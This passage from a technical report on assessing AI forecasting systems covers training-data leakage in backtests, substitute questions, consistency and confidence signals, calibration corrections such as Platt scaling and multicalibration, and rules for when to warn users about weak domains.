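A different language model then audited the search results for one batch and flagged 21 of the 1,377 that the filters had kept, or 1.5%. A larger share of forecasts was exposed, because each one draws on many results. Of the 76 questions that used web search, 14 (18%) had at least one flagged result.

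The audit is fallible. The auditor flagged one page about Ethiopia only because a link on it had a later date in its title. The filter also removed 577 results that the auditor classified as clean, including a page about typical June weather in Dijon. The forecaster would have had those pages in live use, so a backtest can understate accuracy as well as overstate it.

Some leaks come from the questions themselves. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A backtest run today can include that question only if it has already resolved, so the answer must be Yes. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by a certain date. Search filters cannot remove these early outcomes, but scoring by cohort does.

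It is harder to tell how much a model remembers from training. Researchers usually compare its scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data ended, and take better scores on the older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is uninformative. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better relative to the crowd's forecasts on the older half of the questions. A model legitimately has more information about the period just after its training than about later months, and this produces the same pattern as leakage.

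Even slight leakage can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves an honest forecast a fraction w of the way toward the outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − w times its original size. Because the Brier score squares errors,

share of the score removed = 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

When w is 0.5, the leak cuts the score by 75%. For example, a forecast of 0.2 made without the leak, for an event that happened, becomes 0.6, and its score falls from 0.64 to 0.16. The score improves most where the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. Leakage can therefore distort comparisons between domains. A system might look better at American politics than at African monetary policy partly because its training data included more of the American outcomes.

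To measure the leak, the developer needs a comparison from outside the backtest, such as a second model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. If the tested model's Brier score is 0.05 worse on later questions than on earlier ones, and the second model's is 0.03 worse, the estimated leak is 0.02. This assumes both models lose accuracy equally fast as their knowledge ages. A weak second model that never benefited from recent knowledge would make the estimate too large.

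Another method tests for a sudden jump in error at the date when training ended, because without leakage a model's knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found one such jump among leading models. Five others would have looked suspicious under the usual check, but they found no significant leakage in those models at the dates tested, though small leaks could have escaped detection.

There is little direct evidence on how well backtests predict live accuracy. The AIA Forecaster scored about as well in its live test as on past ForecastBench questions, which is encouraging, but the two question sets may have differed in difficulty. Murphy says the backtest does not establish how the system would perform live.

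### Questions written to fill a thin domain

A developer can have a language model write new questions instead of returning to old ones. For Kenya, these could cover next month's inflation figure or exchange rate, and the outcomes would be known within weeks. In the earlier example of a forecaster with six domains, another 100 independent questions about space would raise the weight on the space score from 0.18 to 0.71 and reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.027 to 0.016.

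*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them automatically, about 29% of them as Yes. People checked a sample of 100 by hand and found three questions that needed annulling because they were too flawed to resolve. In this sample, the automatic resolver gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions, partly because it tended to accept search snippets at face value. Careful checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, which is practical for a sample but slow for a whole record.

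A few wrongly recorded outcomes change excess error only slightly. Suppose the forecast is 0.05 and the reference is 0.20. Recording a No as a Yes raises the forecast's Brier score by 0.90 and the reference's by 0.60, so excess error rises by only 0.30. If this happened on 2% of such questions, the average excess error would be 0.006 too high, which is still enough to matter when a domain is close to the warning threshold.

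The larger risk is that generated questions differ from the ones users ask. Questions that a model writes from news articles will over-represent events that already have coverage, and ten questions from one article may depend on the same event. The mismatch is worse when the questions are written from news published after the forecast date. If a company collapses in 2024, few reports from 2025 will discuss its performance, so the backtest will include few questions about it. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked many.

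In domains that have both generated questions and users' questions, the developer can compare the system's excess error on the two. If they are close for American politics, for example, results on generated questions about Kenya are more credible. Finding a reference forecast is harder, because a newly generated question has no market price. The past frequency of similar events is usually the best substitute.

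### Short-term questions in place of long-term ones

Over short periods, a forecaster's accuracy may change little with how far ahead it forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup three times, before each stage opened, a day before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. They scored the forecasts with a three-outcome Brier score (win, draw or loss), which runs from 0 to 2. With search, the average score improved by only 0.0054 between the first and second forecasts and by 0.0021 between the second and third.

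A day-ahead record would therefore have been a good guide to forecasts made somewhat earlier in the same tournament. It would be a much weaker guide to forecasts made years ahead, because teams, players and rules may change. In Le's market data, weather prices in the last hour erred in the opposite direction from those more than a month ahead, so a correction learned from one period would increase the error in the other.

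Long-term questions also tend to depend on a chain of events. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten AI assistants to forecast the whole tournament before it began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the most group-stage results correctly, 46 of 72, but finished sixth on total points. GPT-5.5 Thinking predicted 42 and finished first, mostly because it did better on the knockout rounds. This is only weak evidence that forecasting the two stages takes different skills. All ten assistants got between 42 and 46 group results right, so there was little difference in skill that the final ranking could reflect.

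For rare events, a shorter period does not help much. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of a large earthquake over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. Across 100 independent regions with that risk, 70% of years would have no large earthquake. If the true 30-year chance were 20%, 48% of years would still have none, so one year without a large earthquake does little to show which forecast is right.

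A long-range backtest would avoid the wait for outcomes, but it would need a model trained on nothing written after the forecast date. Murphy mentions Talkie, a model whose training text ends in 1930, but considers it too small and too poor at reasoning to forecast reliably.

Until better models of this kind exist, the most useful short-term questions are about steps toward the distant outcome. For the forecast that respiratory infections will halve by 2040, one could ask whether a nasal spray will pass a large trial by 2028 or whether infections will fall by 5% by 2030. Good answers would show that the system understands the early steps, but not that it can judge how likely they are to add up to a halving. Forecasters may also do about equally well on short-term questions, as superforecasters and specialists did in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, and then the results don't show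 whose long-term forecasts to prefer.

### Consistency between related forecasts

Some errors can be found before any outcome is known, by checking whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, the chance that Kenya's central bank cuts rates by March cannot be higher than the chance that it cuts them by June. This check is especially useful for conditional questions, where outcomes are scarce. If a system gives a 10% chance of a market crash if one party wins, 12% if it loses and 20% overall, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, because the overall figure must lie between the other two. The developer should ask the questions in separate sessions so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

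An inconsistency proves that there is some error, but the error it proves is often small. Suppose a system gives a rate cut a probability of 0.4 and, in a separate session, gives no cut a probability of 0.8, for a total of 1.2. Lowering each by 0.1 reduces their combined Brier score by 0.02, whatever the bank does, so even this obvious mistake adds an average of only 0.01 per forecast. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + d, lowering each by d/2 reduces the combined score by d²/2.

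Passing the test is even weaker evidence, since a system that always answers 0.5 to both questions is consistent. In the World Cup study by Schröder and colleagues, models gave more consistent answers when they had to predict the score before the probabilities, but their accuracy did not measurably change. Brier scores differed by 0.0008, with a 95% interval that included zero.

Murphy tested a stricter kind of consistency. The model had been revising its probability informally after each search, and Murphy instead calculated each revision with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. On the same evidence for 80 questions, the best version of this method did worse than the informal updates, scoring about 0.117 compared with 0.088. The formula relied on the model's ratings of how well each search result fitted a Yes or a No. Poor ratings may explain the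 worse score, since the formula did not correct for them.

These checks are most useful for finding specific faults, such as a misread deadline or condition. The developer has to run them on the model's original answers, because many systems automatically rescale probabilities that do not add up to 1, which hides the fault.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

When several runs of a system give different probabilities for the same question, at least some of them must be wrong about the evidence. The Brier score shows exactly what this disagreement costs:

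average score of the runs = score of their mean + variance between the runs

In the earlier example of runs at 0.2 and 0.8, this is 0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09, and averaging the runs removes the 0.09. Errors that all the runs share remain in the score of the mean and cannot be detected from disagreement between runs.

Disagreement can still be informative if runs vary more on questions that the system understands poorly. The clearest evidence comes from problems with known answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested ways to predict which mathematics problems a small model could solve. On a measure where 1 is perfect, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, nearly as good as the 0.80 from a model trained to predict its own success. Agreement may be less informative in forecasting, though. Good attempts at a mathematics problem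 converge on its one right answer, but forecasting runs can converge on 0.9 because they all found the same misleading article.

In forecasting, agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that they are right, and disagreement may mostly reflect how hard the question is for everyone. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, compared four AI systems with bookmakers' odds. The systems chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. In the eight matches where they differed, the odds were also close to even, so the disagreement gave a user little information beyond the odds. In another eight matches, all four backed the favourite and were wrong. Schröder and colleagues also found that their seven models gave similar probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.943.

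How much the runs disagree also depends on how the developer built the system. On market questions, adding the structured notes that Murphy's system keeps at each step reduced the average standard deviation between runs from 0.094 to 0.030 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its Brier score improved from about 0.045 to 0.025. But for GPT-5.4, the notes slightly increased the spread and had no clear effect on accuracy.

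A threshold set on one version therefore does not carry over to the next. If the system without notes warned users whenever the spread exceeded 0.08, the same rule would rarely trigger a warning once the notes were in use, even on questions where the new version was still weak. The developer has to reset the threshold after every change to the model or its instructions.

In Murphy's tuning, shrinking forecasts when runs disagreed brought no benefit. This is evidence against using disagreement to change the probability, but weaker evidence against using it in a warning, because forecasts can be less accurate where runs disagree without being consistently too extreme.

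### The model's own statement of confidence

A model's output can also include its confidence in the forecast. This is separate from the forecast probability, since a model can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's subjective experience is not a reliable sign of their accuracy. The 2026 studies suggest that a model's stated confidence contains some information, but perhaps not the information a warning needs.

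The most favourable result comes from Schröder and colleagues, who ranked each model's World Cup forecasts by its stated confidence. From the lowest group to the highest, the average three-outcome Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of correct picks rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. But a forecaster with no special insight into its own ability could produce the same pattern. Suppose its probabilities are perfectly calibrated and it feels more confident when a match has a clear favourite:

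| Forecast (win, draw, loss) | Expected Brier score | Expected share of correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.634 | 48% |
| 0.73, 0.17, 0.10 | 0.428 | 73% |

These figures are very close to the real ones. The confidence ratings may only have separated easy matches from hard ones, which the probabilities already do. To show that confidence identifies weak forecasts, a study would have to compare the high- and low-confidence groups on excess error, for example relative to bookmakers' odds.

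Confidence levels also cannot be compared between models, because one model's 73% can mean the same as another's 61%. Among the ten assistants that Shianifar and Faiud tested, Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest average confidence (73%) and got 43 of 72 matches right, while Perplexity had the lowest (61%) and got 42. Across all ten, average confidence had almost no correlation with the share of correct results (−0.06), though the correlation could hardly have been informative when the assistants were nearly equal in accuracy.

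KalshiBench shows overconfidence more clearly. Nel found that when its five models stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, despite explicit instructions to be calibrated. The models were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was 71% when it was wrong and 75% when it was right, the latter calculated from the published averages. For the other four, the gap was about two to seven percentage points. These figures compare confidence with the model's yes-or-no answer, so the recording fault described earlier should affect them less than it affected the Brier scores.

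However, all four systems in the World Cup test by Ding and colleagues were underconfident, meaning their top picks won more often than they had forecast. Favourites in general won more often than the odds implied, so the underconfidence may be due more to the tournament than to any trait of the models. A correction for overconfidence learned on Kalshi would have made these forecasts worse.

Ding and colleagues also asked the systems to assess their forecasts after each match. Gemini described 86% of its wrong picks as incorrect, but ChatGPT did so for only 36% and called most of the others partially correct. The systems had the final score when they answered, so this does not test whether they can predict which of their forecasts will be wrong. But it suggests that a developer should score forecasts against the recorded outcome rather than rely on the model's own assessment.

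Training can improve a model's self-assessment. Yang and colleagues asked six small models to predict whether they could solve a problem before attempting it. With instructions alone, their predictions scored between 0.49 and 0.74 on mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions raised this to between 0.75 and 0.89 without reducing the models' ability to solve the problems. To get the training labels, the researchers had each model attempt every problem five times and checked the answers. A forecaster would need resolved questions to get such labels, so the method is least available in domains that lack them.

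The system's activity log may be more useful than its self-assessment. In the World Cup study by Schröder and colleagues, models that could search the web did so for only 84.5% of forecasts, and one did so less than half the time. Access to search improved the average score by 0.023. If the log shows that the system did not search, its record with search is a poor guide to that forecast.

### How much weight each substitute deserves

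Backtests, generated questions and short-term questions all produce an excess error, so the system can combine them with live results. It has to allow for the possibility that each substitute is biased. Suppose that the excess error on a substitute differs from the live figure by an amount that varies between domains with a standard deviation of b. If s is again the standard deviation per question, m substitute questions are worth

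equivalent live questions = s² / (s²/m + b²).

With s = 0.2, 200 substitute questions would be worth the following. The values of b are only illustrations.

| Substitute | Assumed b | Value of 200 questions | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions on the same topic and time span | 0.02 | 67 live questions | 100 |
| Backtest with leak controls | 0.03 | 36 | 44 |
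| Short-term questions for a long-term domain | 0.06 | 11 | 11 |

More questions reduce chance error but not bias, so even a backtest with a million questions would provide only as much evidence as 44 live ones here. The developer can estimate b in domains that have both substitute and live results, using the same method as for the spread between domains. No such domain exists yet for forecasts to 2040, so the developer has to make a cautious guess at b.

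In the space domain, for example, ten live questions gave a 42% chance that the true excess error was above 0.02. A 200-question backtest lowers that chance to 30% if it shows zero excess error and raises it to 66% if it shows an excess error of +0.05.

Consistency, disagreement and stated confidence do not measure excess error, so the developer should leave them out of this calculation until it has shown that they predict excess error. To test a signal, the developer can rank resolved questions by it, within a single version of the system, and compare excess error at the top and bottom of the ranking. If only the raw Brier score differs, the signal identifies questions that are hard for everyone, and a user would gain nothing from switching to the reference.

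As live outcomes accumulate, they should gradually replace the substitutes. In the space example, the backtest has 40% of the weight in the combined estimate, the ten live questions have 11%, and the average of all domains has the rest. After 100 live questions, the backtest would have 20% and the live questions 55%.

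## Correcting the probability in weak domains

When a track record shows an error with a clear size and direction, the system should correct the error before warning users. If events it gives a probability of 0.9 in some domain happen only 75% of the time, it should report 0.75. Showing 0.9 with a warning would leave users to guess at an error the system has already measured. The warning should cover only the weakness that remains after the correction.

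### Log-odds and Platt scaling

Most corrections adjust the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.9 has 2.2 and 0.1 has −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any corrected value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope, a, and adds an offset, b:

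log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(p) + b

The developer chooses the values of a and b that give the lowest log loss on resolved questions. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The slope moves forecasts toward or away from 0.5, and the offset moves all of them toward Yes or No.

| Correction | 0.10 becomes | 0.50 becomes | 0.90 becomes | Error that it suits |
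|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.9, offset −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.81 | Forecasts lean toward Yes |
| Slope 0.6, no offset | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | Forecasts are too extreme |
| Slope 1.73, no offset | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Forecasts are too cautious |

Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change which questions have higher probabilities than others, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a separate slope and offset for each model on each of three biological datasets. Calibration error fell, but the chance that a true case ranked above a false one changed by at most 0.003.

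### An offset for each domain

Murphy also tested a hierarchical version of Platt scaling. It uses one slope and one offset for all questions, plus a further offset δ for each question source s, such as Polymarket or FRED:

log-odds(corrected) = a × log-odds(p) + b + δₛ

When fitting the formula, Murphy adds the sum of the squared δ values to the log loss. This penalty keeps a source's offset small unless many outcomes support a larger one. Suppose the shared slope is 1, the shared offset is 0, and in one domain, half of the events to which the system gives a probability of 0.7 happen. Without the penalty, the correction would change 0.7 to 0.50 no matter how few questions had resolved. With the penalty, and with log loss summed over questions, it changes 0.7 to 0.59 after ten questions and to 0.52 after 100.

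An offset works well when a system's probabilities in a domain are generally too high or too low. It cannot fix forecasts that are too extreme in both directions. In the first row of the table, the correction lowers 0.90 to a less extreme 0.81, but it also lowers 0.10, which makes that forecast more extreme. An offset can therefore correct overconfidence or underconfidence only roughly, and only in domains where most forecasts are on the same side of 0.5.

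### A slope for each domain

Correcting forecasts that are overconfident at both high and low probabilities requires a slope below 1. For Claude Opus 4.5's most extreme forecasts in Nel's Kalshi test, a slope of 0.39 and an offset of −0.30 would change 0.05 to 0.19 and 0.95 to 0.70, matching how often those events happened. An offset alone could not do this, because it would move both forecasts in the same direction.

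A slope takes more data to estimate than an offset. Every resolved question helps show whether forecasts lean toward Yes, but questions forecast near 0.5 provide almost no information about the slope. Any error in the slope is also multiplied by the forecast's log-odds, so it matters most for forecasts near 0 or 1. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often. Correcting a forecast of 0.9 with a given precision then takes about 3.5 times as many questions with a slope as with an offset. If the record contains only forecasts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it takes almost 11 times as many.

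The developer can shrink a domain's slope toward the overall slope, as with excess error. Suppose a domain's fitted slope is 0.6, the overall slope is 1, and true slopes vary between domains with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Resolved questions | Standard error of the slope | Weight on the domain's slope | Slope used | 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
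| 400 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

With 25 questions, about one in six perfectly calibrated forecasters would get a fitted slope of 0.6 or lower by chance, so the small correction in the first row is appropriate.

Le shrank the slopes of market prices in a similar way. Adjusting for estimation error reduced the gap between the slope for politics and the lower average for all topics from 0.156 to 0.107. The model's standard errors allowed for correlation between trades on the same event, and were about 50 times those that treated every trade as independent. A developer who ignored this correlation would shrink the slopes far too little.

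### Pulling a forecast toward a reference

The system can also blend its forecast p with a reference forecast r, giving its own forecast a weight of w:

log-odds(blend) = w × log-odds(p) + (1 − w) × log-odds(r)

Blending a forecast of 0.90 and a market price of 0.60 in log-odds, with equal weights, gives 0.79, while an ordinary average gives 0.75. Log-odds give more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1, which is dangerous when such a forecast is a mistake. For example, a forecast of 0.999 and a price of 0.20 blend to 0.94. Murphy's system does not submit probabilities above 0.98 or below 0.02, and applying that limit to the forecast before blending would give 0.78. The Brier score of an ordinary average is never worse than the average of the two separate scores, but a log-odds blend does not have this guarantee.

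The excess error in the domain determines how much weight the system's forecast deserves. If e is the excess error and D is the average squared gap between forecast and reference, an ordinary average has a Brier score of

reference's score + w × e − w(1 − w) × D,

which is lowest when

w = 1/2 − e / (2D).

The developer raises a result below 0 to 0 and lowers a result above 1 to 1. A system that is exactly as accurate as its reference gets half the weight. The developer can calculate the gap D without outcomes, so only e depends on the track record. In the earlier six-domain example, the forecaster had an observed excess error of +0.08 on ten questions about space. If its forecasts typically differ from the reference by 0.2, D is 0.04 and the formula gives −0.5, so the system would ignore its own forecast because of ten questions. The shrunken estimate of +0.015 gives a more reasonable weight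 of 0.31. In politics, where the estimate was −0.018, the same D gives a weight of 0.73.

A forecaster that does worse than the market can still improve on the market price when the two are averaged. Alur and colleagues fitted the best weighted average of the AIA Forecaster and the market price on their 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. It gave the forecaster a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106 (lower is better), compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the forecaster alone. On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the forecaster's 0.075. The forecaster had already seen the price on those questions, so averaging probably counted the same information twice.

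The reference may need correcting too. In Le's data, Kalshi contracts priced at 0.75 paid out about 89% of the time in politics but 69% of the time in weather. Blending with an uncorrected political price would often pull a good forecast too close to 0.5.

### When there is no reference forecast

If a question has neither a market price nor a past frequency, Murphy's formula for pulling forecasts toward a reference uses 0.5 as the reference. This assumes that Yes and No are equally likely, which is often far from true. In ForecastBench's past data, violence in a country increased in 23% of questions and rose tenfold in almost none. Suppose the system gives a tenfold rise a probability of 0.05. Pulling this halfway to 0.5 in log-odds raises it to 0.19. If no such rise occurs, the Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.035.

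Platt scaling can cause the same problem, because a slope below 1 with no offset pulls every forecast toward 0.5. To pull forecasts toward another frequency r, the developer can set the offset to (1 − a) × log-odds(r), where a is the slope. With a slope of 0.6 and a past frequency of 25%, a forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.15.

For a new kind of question, the system could use the share of all its past questions that resolved Yes. On Kalshi this share was 38% overall and 24% for weather, but it depends on how questions are worded. "Will the minister resign this year?" and "Will the minister stay in office all year?" ask about the same event but usually resolve in opposite ways. A frequency from such a broad mix of questions deserves little weight, and it may be better to leave the forecast unchanged and treat the track record as thin.

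### Calibration in many groups at once

The question about Kenya's central bank belongs to economics, Africa and several other domains, and their separate corrections may conflict. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group at the same time, even where groups overlap. Fedorova and colleagues describe a standard way to achieve this by repeating one correction:

1. For each group and each forecast value, compare the forecast with how often the events happened.
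2. Find the combination with the largest value of (share of all questions) × (gap between forecast and frequency)².
3. Replace the forecasts there with the observed frequency.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

For example, suppose a system has 1,000 resolved questions and gave a probability of 0.8 to 100 of them. Of those 100, 40 were about economics, and 60% of these resolved Yes. Grouped by region, the same 100 include 20 about Africa, and 70% of these resolved Yes. The value in step 2 is 0.04 × 0.2² = 0.0016 for economics and 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002 for Africa, so the system first lowers the economics forecasts to 0.6. This reduces its Brier score on the record by exactly 0.0016.

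Ten of the African questions were also about economics and now have a forecast of 0.6. If five of them resolved Yes, a further correction could lower their forecast to 0.5, but it would rely on only ten outcomes. The developer should therefore set a minimum group size and test the corrections on questions not used to fit them.

The usual tolerance is also loosest for small groups. The definition that Fedorova and colleagues use allows the average squared gap within a group to be as large as the tolerance divided by the group's share of all questions. With a tolerance of 0.001, a group with half the questions can pass with a typical gap of up to 0.045, while a group with 1% of the questions can pass with one of up to 0.32.

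Recent theory shows how slowly the error falls as outcomes accumulate. Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025), in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration*, studied forecasters that learn from each outcome as it arrives. Their bound on the error after T questions is proportional to

T^(−1/3) × √log(6T × number of groups).

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes eight times as many questions. After 1,000 questions, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the bound by only 19%. But this measure also averages over all questions, so a group with 1% of them can add at most 0.01 to the error, even if every forecast in it is completely wrong.

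Questions with more possible answers need much more data. The worst-case rates in Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues' *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) imply that halving the error takes 64 times as many questions when there are five possible outcomes. Their own method does better when the true probabilities follow a simple pattern. If those probabilities never change, halving the error takes only about four times as many questions. Both papers prove bounds that hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, but they do not specify the constants, so a developer cannot use the results to calculate how many questions a real forecaster needs.

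Fedorova and colleagues found that adding groups based on a model's reasoning to groups based on topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. This practical evidence is encouraging, but the questions had known answers and were not forecasts.

### Widening intervals for numerical questions

For a question such as next year's inflation rate, the system may give a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko's QuantSightBench tests such ranges with 1,000 questions, including one about the 2025 silver supply deficit, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. The 11 models tested could search news articles from January to August 2025, and the questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026.

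All 11 models were overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, GPT-5.4's 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's only 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the latest models may be less overconfident. Asking for a particular confidence level also helps. When the prompt did not, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer only 68.2% of the time.

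If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, GPT-5.4's ranges would have to be about 1.4 times as wide to contain 90% of answers. Real errors may include more large misses, so it is safer to calculate the widening from past questions. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes conformal adjustment, a way to do this without assuming any particular distribution:

1. On each resolved question, measure how far the answer fell outside the range. If it fell inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
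2. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. Move both ends of each new range outward by that distance.

If the chosen distance is 0.5 percentage points, a range of 4% to 6% becomes 3.5% to 6.5%. When the quantities differ greatly in size, the developer can do the calculation on their logarithms, so that each range widens by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

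The method needs at least nine resolved questions for 90% ranges, because with fewer the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list. Even with more, the 90% is an average over the records that the system might have had. The true share of future answers inside the ranges varies around that average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for 19 past questions and 2.1 points for 199. The method also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. If the record mixes small and large quantities, the ranges may be too wide for one kind and too narrow for the other, even if they contain 90% of answers overall.

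A very wide range always contains the answer but is useless, so QuantSightBench also uses an interval score, where lower is better. For 90% ranges, the basic score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the answer misses it. If inflation turns out to be 7%, a range of 4% to 6% scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22, while a range of 3% to 8% scores 5. The benchmark applies this formula to the logarithms of the values so that questions with large numbers do not dominate the total.

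### How much corrections have helped

A slope above 1 helped the AIA Forecaster, whose probabilities were too cautious. Alur and colleagues used a slope of √3, or 1.73, taken from earlier research. On ForecastBench, it improved the Brier score of the plain average of ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A slope fitted on other questions from the same benchmark did slightly better, at 0.1071, but one fitted on a different benchmark reached only 0.1104, nearly halving the gain. A slope above 1 also makes a forecast worse whenever it is on the wrong side of 0.5.

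In a later test, the same slope made forecasts from GPT-5.1 with search less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). The forecasts appear to come from single runs, which are usually more extreme than averages and so have less need for a slope above 1. A developer therefore has to refit the correction whenever the model or the way the system combines runs changes.

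Murphy found small gains for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, but no statistically clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model. Gains are measured on an index where a one-point increase would lower a Brier score of 0.09 to about 0.084. For Kimi, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the model was given market prices and 1.48 when it was not, while the hierarchical version added 0.98 and 1.80. Even Kimi's gains may be overstated, because the correction for one forecast could use data from the same question asked for another date.

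Corrections may work better when they use the forecaster's reasoning as well as its probability. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to revise each forecast using the system's reasoning on that question and on related ones. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when the small model was not given the reasoning. But averaging ten runs of the original forecaster lowered it by 6.6%, and the trained model was not significantly better than that (p = 0.21). Averaging requires no resolved questions, so it is the better first step in a domain that has few of them.

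### Why the user still needs to know about a thin record

A corrected probability does not show how much evidence supports the correction. In the earlier table, a fitted slope of 0.6 lowered a forecast of 0.90 to 0.82 with 400 resolved questions, but only to 0.88 with 25. A user comparing the two would see more confidence in the domain where there is less evidence about the system's errors. This happens because shrinkage pulls the correction in a domain with few resolved questions toward the system's usual behaviour, which may not apply there. With no resolved questions, the user would see the system's usual forecast.

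The system therefore has to keep the reliability estimate and its uncertainty alongside the corrected probability. It should calculate that estimate from corrected forecasts, using corrections fitted on other questions. If it used the original forecasts, it would warn users about errors it had already removed. If it fitted and scored the correction on the same outcomes, the domain would look more reliable than it is, especially when the domain has few resolved questions.

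## Deciding when to warn and when to decline to answer

Once the system has a corrected probability and a reliability estimate for the domain, it has to choose a response.

| Response | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | The forecaster is unlikely to be weak in the domain |
| Answer with a warning | Weakness is fairly likely, but the forecast may still help |
| Reference forecast only | The track record shows that the forecast adds nothing to the reference |
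| Abstention | Neither the forecast nor a reference would improve on what the user already has |

The system should rarely give only the reference forecast, because its own forecast, even if weak, can still improve a blend of the two. If the two forecasts typically differ by 0.2, the best weight on the system's own forecast falls to zero only when its error exceeds the reference's by 0.04.

The case for deferring to a reference forecast is clearer when the system can tell in advance which questions the reference will forecast better. Lee and colleagues propose that a system choose between forecasting directly, searching first and deferring to the market price. In their test, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than the market overall, with a skill of −0.068, but it beat the market on the 229 of its 750 forecasts where the price was between 0.3 and 0.7. If it had used the market price for the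 rest, it would have matched the market on those and beaten it overall. This price range was chosen after seeing the results, so the rule would need testing on new markets.

### Weighing a needless warning against a missing one

A needless warning leads a user to discount a good forecast. A missing one lets the user rely on a forecast when the reference would have been better. Suppose the first mistake costs 1 and the second costs 4, and let c be the chance that the forecaster is weak in the domain. The expected costs are

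warning: (1 − c) × 1

no warning: c × 4

The warning is cheaper when 4c is greater than 1 − c, which means when c is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In general,

warn when c > cost of a needless warning / (cost of a needless warning + cost of a missing one).

For each of the forecaster's six domains, the earlier example gave the probability that the true excess error was above 0.02. Applying the rule to those probabilities leads to warnings in three domains.

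| Domain | Chance of weakness | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of no warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | about 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | No warning |
| Economics | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.12 | No warning |
| Sports | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.64 | No warning |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.68 | Warn |
| Space | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.68 | Warn |
| New domain | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Warn |

If users ask about the six domains equally often, the rule has a total expected loss of 2.67, compared with 4.72 for warning in every domain and 5.12 for never warning. The question about Kenya's central bank had a 43% chance of weakness, so it also gets a warning.

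In all three domains with a warning, the forecaster is more likely to be sound than weak, so most warnings at this threshold will be needless. That is the right result when missing a weakness is four times as bad as warning needlessly.

Other costs change the decisions:

| Cost of a missing warning | Threshold | Domains with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 0.33 | Health, space |
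| 4 | 0.20 | Health, space, new domain |
| 9 | 0.10 | Health, space, new domain, sports |
| 39 | 0.025 | All except politics |

A forecaster could reasonably respond differently to someone who is curious about an outcome than to someone who is about to spend money on it, even if both ask the same question. A developer who cannot learn what a user has at stake has to assume typical stakes, and should say what they are.

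The decisions are just as sensitive to the assumed spread of skill between domains. With the smallest of the three spreads considered earlier, the chances for health, space and the new domain all fall below 0.2, and none gets a warning. If we average over the three spreads, all three domains still get warnings.

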